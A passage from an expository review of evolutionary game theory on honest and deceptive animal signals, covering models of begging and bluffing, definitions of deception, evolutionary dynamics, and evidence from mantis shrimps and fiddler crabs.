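| Johnstone and Grafen's model | Yes (94%) | Yes (60% rises to 94%) | Yes |

The signal in the last row, from the earlier example in which 10% of beneficiaries always signal, is honest on average in every sense.

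A signal worth heeding has to be informative, because otherwise a receiver could do as well by choosing whom to answer at random. But an informative signal can persist without being worth heeding, and not only in begging. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated thousands of random games with free signals. They found rare equilibria in which signals guided the receiver's choices even though sender and receiver ranked those choices in opposite orders in every state. In one example, the receiver could make the same choice after every signal and lose nothing, like a parent at the hybrid equilibrium. They call that example "very fragile", though they found others in which information was harder to lose.

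### "Not even on average"

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, go further than Grafen, writing that signals can persist without being honest, "not even on average", and citing three earlier papers by Számadó. They do not say which meaning of "honest on average" they reject. Their glossary defines an honest signal as one consistently correlated with some attribute of the signaller, which is closest to "informative". But Számadó's models of threats mainly show that signals need not be mostly true.

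In the version of Enquist's game where bluffers fight, all strong animals and some weak ones show signal A. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, including a prize of 24 and a loss of 17 for a weak animal that fights a strong one, but only 20 of 100 animals are strong. At equilibrium, 71 weak animals bluff and nine are honest, so 78% of A signals are false.

Signal A is still slightly informative, because it raises the chance that a rival is strong from 20% to 22%. An honest weak animal does better to leave when a rival shows A. If it fought every such rival, it would gain 2 from each bluffer but lose 17 to each strong animal, for an average loss of about 2.2 per fight.

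In the earlier population made up entirely of strong animals, the signal of weakness is always false, but rivals still gain by responding to it because it predicts retreat. The signal is uninformative only about strength, which does not vary.

Neither case shows that a signal can last if receivers lose on average by heeding it. Receivers that ignored such a signal would do better, so the population would not be at equilibrium. Receivers may lose for a while before they adapt, but at equilibrium they must at least break even. Számadó is therefore right that most signals can be false, but receivers' interests still limit lying in his models.

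### If receivers know the odds, who is lying?

Hurd and Enquist (2005), in *A strategic taxonomy of biological communication*, object to calling some signals at equilibrium dishonest, because receivers respond correctly to the odds they face. Hurd compares Johnstone and Grafen's model to a city in which 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit and every $20 bill buys $19 worth of goods. People expect only $19 worth of goods for each bill, so the counterfeits deceive nobody. Similarly, if half of a bird's alarm calls are false and its flock responds as if there were a 50% chance of a predator, the flock is gambling with known odds. Hurd would rather call such signals ambiguous. By his standard, any signalling system at an evolutionary equilibrium is honest.

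"Ambiguous" describes how much receivers learn, but not which signallers profit from the ambiguity. Functional definitions of deception are meant to identify those signallers without referring to intentions. One is the definition given at the start, which Hurd paraphrased from Searcy and Nowicki. To apply it, a biologist must judge which state the signal indicates from what the signal is correlated with and how receivers respond.

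Searcy and Nowicki's definition allows two counts of the deceptive signals from Johnstone and Grafen's class 2, the distant relatives that always signal. Four of the ten signals are deceptive if the signal means "thirsty", and all ten are if it means "thirsty and closely related". The definition allows either meaning because the signal is correlated with both states and giving is, on average, a good response to both.

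Searcy and Nowicki's definition is harder to apply to the hybrid equilibrium in which five calls in six are false. They infer that a signal means X partly because signallers "usually" produce it in association with X, but most calls in this equilibrium come from healthy chicks. The definition works only if a correlation with need is enough to make a call mean "needy", even when most callers are healthy.

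The philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception in terms of probabilities. He counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if signallers send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense, compared with what would happen if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise this definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

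Fallis and Lewis think this definition counts too many signals as misleading. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups, and a player lifts the third cup and finds nothing. If the ball is under the second cup, the player has learned only something true, but the probability that they should give to the first cup, where the ball isn't, has risen from a third to a half. The same shift occurs in Lachmann and Bergstrom's example when needy and healthy beneficiaries share a signal that desperate ones do not use. Skyrms's definition counts the healthy ones as deceivers when they receive something that a fully informed donor would keep. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic deception*, also warns against counting useful but ambiguous information as deceptive, and argues that deception requires a sender to exploit the receiver strategically.

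Fallis and Lewis still define deception as sending a misleading signal that benefits the sender, but count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The benefit must also explain why the signal is not accidental, for example because sending it is part of an equilibrium. They drop the requirement that the receiver be worse off, since the receiver's loss does not help explain why anyone sends the signal.

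If thirst is the only state that matters, both definitions count the same four class 2 signals as deceptive. A signal from a beneficiary that is not thirsty lowers the probability of the true state from 40% to about 6%, and the signaller benefits. But a donor also cares about class, and including class in the state changes the result.

| State of the beneficiary | Probability before the signal | Probability after the signal |
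|---|---|---|
| Class 1, thirsty | 54% | 84% |
| Class 1, not thirsty | 36% | 0% |
| Class 2, thirsty | 6% | 9% |
| Class 2, not thirsty | 4% | 6% |

The signal now rules out one state and raises the probabilities of the other three in proportion, as lifting the empty cup did. On Skyrms's definition, all ten class 2 signals are deceptive, because they make "class 1, thirsty" more likely and the senders get water that an informed donor would refuse them, but by the reasoning about the cups, none of the signals is even misleading.

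The answer also depends on how one measures accuracy. The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true state, which rises in every case, so no signal is misleading under that rule. The Brier rule sums the squared errors for all the states, and under it all ten class 2 signals are misleading because they leave the donor much more confident of a single false state. Fallis and Lewis leave the choice of rule open because their examples do not depend on it, but this example does.

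Class 2 therefore sends zero, four or ten deceptive signals, depending on the definition, although the animals' behaviour and payoffs are the same in every case. This partly supports Hurd and Enquist's complaint. Calling class 2 dishonest adds nothing to the model's predictions, and the label is useful only to someone who knows which state the signal is meant to indicate.

### Can meaning leave room for lies?

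Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come, which looks like clear deception. Once males have adapted, however, a flash carries only the information that either a mate or a predator is there, which is true. Fallis and Lewis accepted that, as a result, the flash misled males when the mimicry began but no longer does so at equilibrium. They later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

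Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao tie a signal's meaning to the states of the world that help stabilise its use. In Johnstone and Grafen's model, donors gain only by answering thirsty members of class 1, so those encounters keep donors responding. On this approach, the signal would mean something like "thirsty close relative", and all ten class 2 signals would be false. Calls at the hybrid equilibrium would mean "needy" even when most callers are healthy, because only needy callers make it worthwhile for parents to answer. This approach is a better reply to Hurd and Enquist than a definition based on probabilities, because it explains why a signal need not mean everything receivers can infer from it.

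Peter Godfrey-Smith had earlier suggested that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the signal if it became more common. That fits false begging, since parents stop answering if too many healthy chicks call. It also fits class 2, which donors tolerate only while it makes up no more than about 44% of beneficiaries. Fallis and Lewis reply that some misleading signals could become as common as possible without changing the receiver's response. Godfrey-Smith's test may therefore miss some deception, but it does identify the kind that negative frequency dependence can limit.

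McWhirter's definition, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, compares a signaller with the population average, and he applies it to begging chicks. As Fallis and Lewis explain it, a signaller misuses a signal if receivers who know only how the average signaller behaves underestimate the probability of the true state and overestimate that of a false one. If some healthy chicks always call and others never do, the ones that always call are misusing the signal. But if every healthy chick calls with the same probability, none differs from the average, so none misuses it. The definition therefore depends on a difference between signallers that doesn't affect a receiver meeting them for the first time.

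### Trade-offs as a general explanation

Számadó and colleagues propose signalling trade-off theory to explain both honest and deceptive signals. A trade-off exists when an animal cannot increase one thing, such as its number of matings, without reducing another, such as its chance of survival. The theory predicts honesty when animals in different conditions face sufficiently different trade-offs, whether or not honest signalling reduces the signaller's fitness.

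Suppose bright plumage doubles a male's matings but lowers a healthy male's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.6 and a sick male's from 0.4 to 0.1. If fitness is survival multiplied by matings, as in Grafen's example, brightness raises a healthy male's fitness from 0.8 to 1.2 but lowers a sick male's from 0.4 to 0.2, so only healthy males become bright. If brightness instead cut every male's chance of survival by a quarter, a sick male's fitness would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and sick males would become bright too.

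Számadó and colleagues therefore expect lying where the trade-off is the same for signallers in different conditions. For example, if edible and toxic butterflies face the same trade-off in producing a wing pattern, both can produce it. They also expect lying where a trade-off that normally keeps signals honest disappears. A male close to death has little future to protect, so he may gain by displaying as if he were healthy. Biologists call this idea terminal investment, and many studies, but not all, support it. The theory also predicts that deceptive signals burden signallers just as much as honest ones do, so an elaborate display isn't evidence of honesty.

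Johnstone and Grafen's model fits this account well. Lying persists there because the trade-off depends partly on a beneficiary's class, which donors cannot see.

The hybrid equilibrium fits less well. In the example above, a call costs needy and healthy chicks the same, but food is worth three times as much to the needy ones. Their trade-offs differ, yet most calls are false. Számadó and colleagues describe different trade-offs as sufficient for honesty, but they also write in their glossary that a hybrid can evolve when lying costs low-quality signallers too little. The trade-offs therefore have to differ enough to make lying unprofitable.

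Trade-offs also do more to explain who gains by lying than how many liars a signal can support. In the simplest case, when every signaller faces the same trade-off, they all send the same signal and receivers learn nothing. A stable mixture of honest and deceptive signals needs something else to stop lying from spreading, such as parents that answer fewer calls or rivals that attack. If dying males exaggerate their health, females may still gain by choosing bright males as long as dying males are rare, but the theory can't determine how rare without knowing the females' payoffs.

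## Would evolution reach a mixed equilibrium?

Most of the arguments so far show only that no rare alternative can spread once a population is at an equilibrium. This explains why a mixture of honest and deceptive signals would last, but not how a population that started in a different state would reach it. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, treat these as separate questions and argue that biologists often answer the first and assume they have answered both. Hamblin quotes a similar warning from Martin Nowak, who in 1990 called it a "common but misleading conclusion" that evolution tends towards an ESS.

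### Two stable outcomes, unequal chances

Suppose the birds in a flock can use either of two alarm calls, and a call helps only if both birds in a pair use it. Two birds that share the first call gain 1 each, and two that share the second gain 3 each because it carries further. Both calls are ESSs, because if the rest of the flock used one call, no other bird would understand a lone bird that used the other.

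If two-thirds of the flock use the first call, a bird that uses it gains 0.67 on average, while a bird that uses the second call gains 1, so the second call spreads. The first call spreads only if more than three-quarters of the flock already use it.

The equations known as the replicator dynamics describe this process. In their simplest form, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. The average in this flock is 0.78, so the first call's share shrinks at a rate of 0.11 and the second's grows at 0.22. The equations assume a very large population whose members meet at random, with no mutation or random drift.

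An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations from which evolution leads to that outcome. Here the second call's basin contains three-quarters of all possible starting populations, and the first call's contains the other quarter. The ESS test does not reveal this difference because both calls pass it.

Evolution can fail to reach an honest equilibrium even when nobody has a reason to lie. Huttegger and Zollman discuss a game in which the sender and receiver both gain whenever the receiver's action suits the state of the world. With two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, almost every starting population evolves to perfect communication. If one state is nine times as likely as the other, many populations do not, because receivers can do fairly well by always taking the action that suits the common state. With three equally likely states, about 5% of starting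 populations end up with signals that distinguish only some of the states.

### Johnstone and Grafen's cheats rarely evolve from scratch

In Johnstone and Grafen's equilibrium, most beneficiaries signal only when thirsty, a minority of distant relatives always signal, and donors give to whoever signals. Hamblin and Hurd tested this equilibrium with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution by copying successful strategies with occasional random changes.

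Each of the 100 individuals in a population had six genes. Two determined whether it gave water after a signal and after silence. Two determined whether it signaled as a member of class 1, when thirsty and when not, and the last two did the same for class 2. In every generation, each individual played five games against random partners. The program then removed five individuals, mostly unsuccessful ones, and replaced them with copies of individuals from the most successful fifth. A strategy counted as established if at least 80% of the population carried it throughout the last 50 of 500 generations.

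Hamblin and Hurd ran 21,000 of these simulations, 100 for each combination of ten mutation rates and 21 starting populations. The share of individuals that started with the partly dishonest ESS ranged from none to all. When that share was 15% or less, populations nearly always evolved to a different outcome, in which nobody signals and donors give anyway. When it was at least 40% and mutation was rare, the partly dishonest ESS took over in almost every run. At the highest mutation rates, hardly any strategy became established.

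The silent outcome is an evolutionarily stable set, meaning a group of strategies that resist invasion by any strategy outside the group, though not by one another. Some donors give to everyone and others give only to silent beneficiaries, but the two types behave identically while every beneficiary is silent.

Hamblin calculates that the average payoff is also higher in the silent population (1.323) than at the partly dishonest ESS (1.155). In the silent population, every beneficiary gets water and none loses fitness by signalling. The payoffs to individuals in a random population explain the result better than this difference in averages, since a high average payoff does not cause selection to favour an outcome.

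In a random population, about half of donors give after a signal and about half give after silence. Signalling therefore doesn't improve a beneficiary's chance of getting water, and it cuts a class 1 member's chance of survival by 40%. Donors gain about 0.12 by giving to a silent beneficiary, because 60% of beneficiaries are thirsty. They lose about 0.004 by giving to one that signals, because the signal has already lowered the chance of survival that the water would protect. So selection favours beneficiaries that stay silent and donors that give to them.

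It is harder for a signal to evolve in the first place than for lying to evolve once the signal exists. If everyone were honest about thirst and donors responded to signals, a mutant that lied when it was in class 2 would benefit. Lying would then spread, taking the population from full honesty to Johnstone and Grafen's equilibrium.

The simulations used a single set of payoffs, so Hamblin also looked for rival equilibria under other payoffs. A computer drew all eight parameters at random between 0 and 1 and kept the combinations that met Johnstone and Grafen's five conditions. Finding a million such combinations took more than 1.6 billion draws. Every one of them had at least one stable equilibrium besides the partly dishonest ESS.

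In 91% of the combinations, donors in every rival solution give to silent beneficiaries. In the other 9%, donors in at least one rival solution never give. In 15% of the combinations, another stable outcome exists in which silence means thirst, because members of class 1 signal when they do not need water.

These percentages show how often rival equilibria exist. Hamblin did not simulate evolution for the million combinations, so they don't show how often evolution would reach those equilibria. The high rejection rate also doesn't show that the partly dishonest ESS is rare in nature, because real costs and relatedness are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulations do show that the equilibrium can be stable and still evolve only if its strategies are already common at the start.

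Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found a similar result for Maynard Smith's original game using agents that learned by trial and error instead of inheriting their behaviour. Within a range of parameter values, most runs ended with donors giving without a signal, although this outcome was less common near the edge of that range.

### The hybrid is easier to reach than full honesty

Huttegger and Zollman (2010) report in *The Limits of ESS Methodology* that, in simulations of games with a similar conflict of interest, the hybrid equilibrium appeared to have a significantly larger basin of attraction than full honesty. In the hybrid equilibrium, some healthy chicks call and parents answer some calls. In some of the games with costly honest signals, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved to full honesty, and most of the others ended in pooling.

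These results came from particular parameter values. To generalise them, Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which full honesty was an equilibrium. They simulated each game from 1,000 random starting populations, using replicator dynamics in which chicks and parents evolve as separate populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations evolved to full honesty. When they repeated this with 1,000 games that had a hybrid equilibrium, far more populations reached that equilibrium.

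That comparison was indirect because the two sets of games were different. Kane and Zollman compared the two equilibria directly in 1,000 random versions of the game described earlier, in which chicks have both a high-cost call and a low-cost one. The hybrid had the larger basin in the vast majority. Full honesty had the larger basin only when the cost of the high-cost call was close to the lowest they tried and the cost of the other call was almost zero.

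A simple calculation suggests why cost is such an obstacle. A needy chick benefits from calling only if the call raises its chance of being fed by enough to outweigh the cost. In the earlier begging example, food gives a needy chick a net gain of 0.7. If a call costs 0.1, parents must feed callers at least 14 percentage points more often than silent chicks. If it costs 0.35, enough for full honesty, the difference must be at least 50 points. Few random populations start with parents that responsive, so needy chicks usually stop making the costly call before parents come to respond to it.

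Kane and Zollman suggest that when calling barely reduces the caller's fitness, the hybrid equilibrium is so close to the pooling equilibrium that populations have difficulty evolving an effective signal.

Huttegger and Zollman argue that the high costs invoked by the handicap principle can explain why honest signalling would last, but make it hard to explain how it began. They doubt that a model correctly explains why a behaviour is stable if it makes the behaviour stable only by making it unlikely to evolve.

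Wagner found a similar result outside begging, in Spence's game of workers and employers. Full honesty was unlikely to emerge, but partly honest mixtures mattered a great deal. Both findings held under replicator dynamics and under best response dynamics, in which individuals switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff.

The size of a basin is still only a rough guide to what happens in nature, because Kane and Zollman drew payoffs and starting populations at random, and those of real species are not random. They also compared the hybrid only with costly honesty and pooling, and not with other explanations, such as honest signals that have little cost because receivers punish liars. Their simulations make the hybrid more plausible than the handicap principle in this game, but don't show that it is the most likely explanation of real begging.

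### Why populations circle the hybrid

A population evolving towards the hybrid equilibrium may not settle there. In the begging example, a third of healthy chicks lie at equilibrium and parents answer a third of calls. If a third of healthy chicks are lying but parents answer half of calls, lying spreads until parents answer too few calls for lying to benefit chicks. Lying then becomes rarer until parents trust calls again.

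The replicator dynamics bring the population back to exactly where it started, and the cycle repeats. If chicks and parents evolve at the same speed, the share of healthy chicks that lie swings between 14% and 57%, and the share of calls that parents answer swings between 19% and 50%. The share of calls that are true ranges from 88% when lying is rarest to 64% when it is most common. A population that starts closer to the equilibrium follows a smaller loop.

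The averages over a full loop still match the equilibrium. The odds that a healthy chick lies rise when parents answer more than a third of calls and fall when they answer fewer, at a rate proportional to the difference. After a full loop the odds are back where they started, so the rises and falls must cancel, which means parents have answered a third of calls on average. The same reasoning shows that, on average, a third of healthy chicks have lied.

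These closed loops occur when every chick either calls only when needy or always calls, and every parent either answers calls or never gives. Kane and Zollman report that if a few individuals use other strategies, such as calling only when healthy, selection removes them and the population approaches one of the loops. The hybrid is therefore Liapunov stable, which means a population that starts close to it stays close but need not return to it.

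That is too weak for an ESS. Huttegger and Zollman explain why with a result Reinhard Selten published in 1980. In a game with two distinct roles, such as parent and chick, a pair of strategies is an ESS only if any individual that switched would do strictly worse. A mixture can never meet this condition, because individuals have a reason to mix only when two options are equally good, as answering and ignoring calls are for parents at the hybrid.

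In some other games, mixtures can be ESSs because individuals who use the same strategy also meet each other. When two animals fight over food, a strategy that becomes slightly too common may do badly against itself, and selection then reduces its share. In the begging game, parents meet only chicks, so a parent that ignores calls is no worse off until the chicks change their behaviour. The response is therefore delayed, which produces the loops.

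By this standard, only full honesty can be an ESS when the interests of parent and chick conflict. Pooling is not an ESS because parents can change how they would respond to a call that no chick makes. A biologist who looked only for ESSs would therefore find full honesty, which evolution seldom reaches, and miss pooling and the hybrid. Huttegger and Zollman would keep the concept, but they argue that biologists should also model how populations change.

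### What mutation and chance change

Even a small change to the equations can turn closed loops into spirals. Mutation makes them spiral inward because it keeps reintroducing whichever strategy has become rare. Each swing is slightly smaller than the last, and the population approaches a point close to the original hybrid. Kane and Zollman cite a later study by Huttegger and Zollman of a similar game, in which mutation made the hybrid more important.

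Chance has the opposite effect, because random births, deaths and encounters keep pushing a finite population away from equilibrium. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton simulated individual senders and receivers to see whether the hybrid equilibrium would survive this. According to the notes to their published data (2024), they started populations from either full honesty or no signalling and let them evolve for a million generations. They then averaged behaviour over the last 200,000 generations and compared it with the predicted equilibrium.

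Populations reached the hybrid equilibrium under a range of signal costs, but less easily when they began with no signalling. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* reports that the size of the swings mentioned earlier depended on the frequency and size of mutations. Faster evolution on one side could reduce the swings on the other.

The replicator equations show why speed would have this effect. In the loop described above, the share of healthy chicks that lied ranged from 14% to 57%. If parents evolved ten times as fast as chicks, from the same starting point, that share would range only from 27% to 41%, because parents would withdraw their trust before lying had spread far. The rate at which parents answer calls would still swing between 19% and 50%.

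These swings make the model harder to test. A biologist who visited one population for one season might find that 64% or 88% of calls were true when the model predicts 75%, and neither figure would refute it. The paper also presents the oscillations as an opportunity, because full honesty does not predict repeated rises and falls in honesty. But the swings might take many generations, far longer than most field studies last.

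### Did anyone have a working model of bluffing?

Bluffing in fights is more sharply disputed. In Enquist's game, animals signal how strong they are. Signalling itself does them no harm, but the risk of attack deters weak animals from bluffing. Hamblin and Hurd applied their genetic algorithm to this game too, and Hamblin reports that populations reached honest signalling only if most of their members used it from the start. Otherwise they usually evolved until every animal attacked, whatever its rival signalled.

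Universal attack is stable because a weak animal in this game suffers as much when it flees from an attacker as when it fights. If every rival will attack, an animal gains nothing by fleeing and has no reason to look at signals. The only other requirements are that a fight between equals is worth having on average, as it was in the earlier example, and that a strong animal gains by beating a weak one.

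In 2013, Helgesen and colleagues objected that Számadó's 2000 paper and his 2009 paper with Szalai allowed only some of the possible strategies and changed the payoffs. Their own simulations produced no mixture of honest animals and bluffers. They wrote that people may intuitively believe that animals use ambiguous threats, but "there remains no working game theoretical model of such a communication system".

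Számadó replied in 2017 that the two sides had changed too many assumptions at once for anyone to know which ones mattered. His new simulations varied four of them.

| | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues | Számadó (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible strategies | 8 | All 324 | All, grouped into 36 behaviours |
| Two animals that both flee | Lose as if they had fought | Split the prize at no loss | Both versions |
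| Starting population | The 8 strategies | Random | Both versions |
| Parameter combinations | More than 10,000 | 12 | 3,000 from the first study, plus the 12 |

An animal in Enquist's game shows one of two signals and responds to each of its rival's two possible signals in one of three ways, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible behaviours. A complete strategy specifies one behaviour for when the animal is weak and one for when it is strong, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 strategies. In Számadó's simulations each animal inherited its strength and kept it for life, so it used only one of its two behaviours. This left 18 possible behaviours for weak animals and 18 for strong ones.

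Allowing every strategy had the smallest effect. When that was the only change, honest signalling and mixtures with bluffers still evolved often. Changing the payoffs so that two fleeing animals could split the prize without loss had a larger effect. Mixtures became rarer, and in one region of parameter values they went from almost universal to almost absent. But this change alone never eliminated them from every region.

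The starting population and the parameter values had the largest effects. Random starts made populations without signals much more common, whichever payoffs Számadó used. With the 12 parameter combinations from Helgesen and colleagues, signalling nearly always failed to evolve, even when the other conditions favoured it most. Bluffing fell drastically only when Számadó changed at least three of the four assumptions, and almost disappeared only when all four changed.

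The changes that removed bluffing also removed honest signalling, and random starting points reduced honest signalling at least as much as they reduced the mixtures. This weakens Helgesen and colleagues' case specifically against bluffing, because under their assumptions the game doesn't explain honest threats either.

Számadó drew his 3,000 combinations from six regions in which Szalai and Számadó had already found signalling. His results therefore show how well signalling survives a change of assumptions, but not how common it would be across all possible payoffs.

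His test of the other 12 combinations is also less fair than it looks. In four of them, the prize is worth 100 and a strong animal loses only 15 in any fight. Because strength is inherited in his simulations, strong animals always do better than weak ones and take over. Everyone then gains by attacking, so no signal could last, whatever the starting point.

Helgesen and colleagues instead kept the shares of strong and weak animals fixed, and set the harm to a beaten weak animal at either 70 or 50. If half the animals are strong and fleeing has no cost of its own, the conditions given earlier imply that honest signalling is stable when the harm is 70. When it is 50, there is a stable mixture in which half of weak animals bluff, provided that bluffers fight. Since both equilibria exist in principle, the lack of signalling in these cases is evidence about whether populations reach them.

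### Where real signals start

Számadó's main defence is that nobody expects signals to evolve from random behaviour. Animals give away information before they have any signals, and such cues can turn into signals later. He and Szalai suggest that threats may have begun as the first moves of an attack, which then became "frozen" into a display. A rival that backed away from an animal about to strike would have benefited even before those moves served as a signal.

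This is a good reason not to treat a random start as the natural one. It applies to begging too, since a hungry chick may be more restless than a full one before any chick has evolved a call. But starting with Számadó's eight strategies assumes more than an informative cue, because they include animals that already respond to the two signals in the ways the equilibria require. To defend the models fully, someone would have to start with a cue only loosely linked to strength and receivers that ignore it, and show that both sides evolve from there.

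With the earlier numbers for begging, restlessness is a strong enough cue for parents to gain by feeding restless chicks if more than three-quarters of those chicks are needy. If parents then fed restless chicks 20 percentage points more often than quiet ones, a needy chick would gain by exaggerating its restlessness at a cost of 0.1, but not at 0.35. A healthy chick would not yet gain by faking restlessness even at a cost of 0.1, because that requires a difference of 33 points. The signal would therefore start out honest, and healthy chicks would begin to fake it only as parents came to trust it more.

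## Do animals show stable mixtures of honest and deceptive signals?

One successful bluff shows that animals deceive each other, but not that honest and deceptive signals form a stable mixture. Judging by the models, a stable mixture should meet four conditions: biologists can measure how often the signal is false, receivers still respond to it, lying benefits the liar less as it becomes more common, and the mixture lasts for many generations.

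The hybrid equilibrium also predicts that some animals will lie while others in the same condition don't, and that receivers will respond to the same signal in different ways. Bergstrom and colleagues suggested experiments to distinguish partly honest signalling from costly honesty, and the main thing to look for is this variation among both signallers and receivers. Biologists can easily overlook it because they may treat the scatter in a plot of signals against condition as noise.

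Much of the evidence comes from mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs, cuttlefish and song sparrows. The studies below meet the first two tests fairly well but provide only indirect evidence on the other two.

### Mantis shrimps that threaten while soft

Mantis shrimps of the genus *Gonodactylus* live in cavities and defend them with club-like limbs. For four to ten days after moulting, they are too soft to hurt a hard-shelled intruder. In a 1983 experiment (described in Mykietiak 2010, *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*), Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell let a resident settle into a cavity in a small arena and then added a hard-shelled intruder. Soft residents threatened the intruder by leaning out and spreading their limbs in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in 4 of 19 and tended to attack instead. If an intruder ignored the threat, soft residents always fled.

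The share of threats that are bluffs depends on how many residents are soft, as well as on how often soft residents bluff. If all residents behaved as they did in the arena, 18% of threats would be bluffs if 5% of residents were soft, and 32% if 10% were. The shares are this high because hard residents seldom threaten.

Adams watched hundreds of confrontations between mantis shrimps, and the University of Rochester reports that newly moulted animals often used threats to drive off opponents that could easily have killed them.

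Intruders have some reason to heed the display, because part of it is associated with real strength. In a related species, *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*, rivals assess a coloured spot on the limbs during contests. *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* cites evidence that mantis shrimps with darker spots have more effective weapons. But *Multimodal signals* reports that the spot's colour and brightness varied only weakly with body length and not with body condition.

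This behaviour fits Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model, in which the weakest and strongest residents threaten and those in between do not. Steger and Caldwell's experiment supports only the prediction about the weakest residents, because it did not compare hard residents of different strengths. Two of the 17 soft residents didn't threaten, too few to suggest that soft animals choose at random.

Every mantis shrimp moults, so each generation has opportunities to bluff. Selection could still remove threats by animals that are soft from moulting if intruders stopped believing threats. Steger and Caldwell did not vary how common soft residents were, so their experiment cannot show whether bluffing works less well when it is more common.

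### Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which can make up 40% of his body mass. Males compare claws before they fight, and a large claw can make a rival back down. A male sometimes sheds this claw during a fight or a predator's attack. He then grows another that is about as long but lighter, more slender and permanently weaker.

In 2000 Patricia Backwell and colleagues described these regrown claws as dishonest signals in *Uca annulipes*, a species in which 16–44% of males have them. Bywater (2015) gives a similar range, 10–45%, for fiddler crab populations. In *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008) found a lower share in *Uca mjoebergi* in Darwin, Australia, where 20 of 269 males (7.4%) had regrown claws.

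Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, tested what the claws signal by measuring how hard crabs of the same species pinched a force sensor and how firmly they resisted being pulled out of artificial burrows. Regrown claws closed with less force than original claws of the same size. Among males with original claws, a longer claw went with a stronger pinch and a firmer hold on the burrow, even after the researchers allowed for body size, but the length of a regrown claw predicted neither.

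Rivals don't seem to distinguish regrown claws from original ones. Reaney and colleagues watched each resident for half an hour. In that time, wandering males challenged 28 of the 77 residents with regrown claws and 27 of the 86 with original claws. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

A regrown claw is a greater disadvantage once a fight starts, at least for residents. Lailvaux and colleagues found that residents with original claws won 92 of 98 fights against intruders that also had original claws, while residents with regrown claws won only 24 of 34. Intruders with regrown claws did no worse than other intruders. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest this is because an intruder can choose whom to fight, whereas a resident has to fight any challenger or lose his burrow. In 20 of 27 pairs of similar-sized neighbours, the male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first.

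Reaney and colleagues also found that females approached males with regrown claws more often than other males, but none of the 33 males that mated had a regrown claw. The researchers think males with regrown claws hold poorer burrows, which females inspect before mating. The lack of matings could be due to chance, though. Regrown claws occurred on 7.4% of males, so even if claw type made no difference to mating, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the 33 had one.

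Bluffers were more common in a Japanese population of *Uca lactea* that Muramatsu and Koga describe in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*. Of the 139 males whose fights they recorded, 29 had regrown claws. These males fought rivals with original claws 42 times, close to the 40 expected from random pairing, so rivals did not single them out. Males with regrown claws tended to fight smaller opponents and usually gave up before the last stage of a fight, in which each male tries to fling the other. Even so, they won 15 of 36 fights against males with original claws.

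Muramatsu and Koga's counts also show how much a long claw helps when it is weak.

| Claws of the two males | Fights that the male with the longer claw won |
|---|---|
| Longer claw original, shorter claw regrown | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Both claws of the same type | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| Longer claw regrown, shorter claw original | 13 of 22 (59%) |

Muramatsu and Koga argue that males with original claws have tactics against bluffing. These males persist against rivals with longer claws, and they tend to fight rivals whose large claw is on the same side as their own, which makes it easier to lock claws and test a rival's strength. Same-side fights made up 63% of fights when both males had original claws, compared with 40% when at least one had a regrown claw.

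We would expect this caution from receivers that know some signals are false. But the results in the table could look the same if males with original claws fought as usual and weak claws failed on contact. To show that persistence is a response to bluffing, biologists would have to find that males persist more where regrown claws are more common.

### What limits the number of weak claws?

Johnstone and Grafen's model is the closest match to the crabs, although kinship plays no part in these fights. A male that loses a claw and regrows it joins a hidden class that sends the same signal as stronger males. This class persists even when its members do badly, because males lose claws in every generation. Biologists described regrown claws in *Uca lactea* in 1973, and Muramatsu and Koga still found many in 2011. This is reasonable evidence that the false signal lasts, but not that its frequency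 is stable.

In that model, receivers' payoffs limit the number of liars but don't determine exactly how many there are. The fights studied by Lailvaux and colleagues suggest how such a limit could arise. Intruders with original claws won 6% of their fights against residents with original claws and 29% against residents with regrown ones. If 7.4% of residents had regrown claws, an intruder with original claws would win about 8% of his fights overall, compared with 16% if 44% of residents had them. Challenging a resident would be about twice as likely to succeed in the second case, so intruders should do it more often. Lailvaux and colleagues mention frequency dependence as a possible constraint on bluffing, but they did not test it.

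Comparing species cannot replace that test. Regrown claws are common in *Uca annulipes* and rare in *Uca mjoebergi*, yet males with them appear to do better in *U. annulipes*, where Backwell and colleagues found no mating disadvantage. If the species were otherwise alike, this would contradict negative frequency dependence. But Reaney and colleagues suggest that regrown claws may be rarer where a weak claw harms males more, because males there may be more reluctant to shed the original.

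Candice Bywater and Robbie Wilson compared crab populations with different levels of competition. According to the University of Queensland's *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012), males had large, strong claws where there were many rivals and large but relatively weak ones where there were few. Bywater and Wilson attribute this to males in sparse populations fighting less, which makes rivals less likely to expose a weak claw. The finding suggests that how much males benefit from deception affects how common it is. It does not show that deception becomes less beneficial as it becomes more common, and sparse populations might also differ in food or predators.

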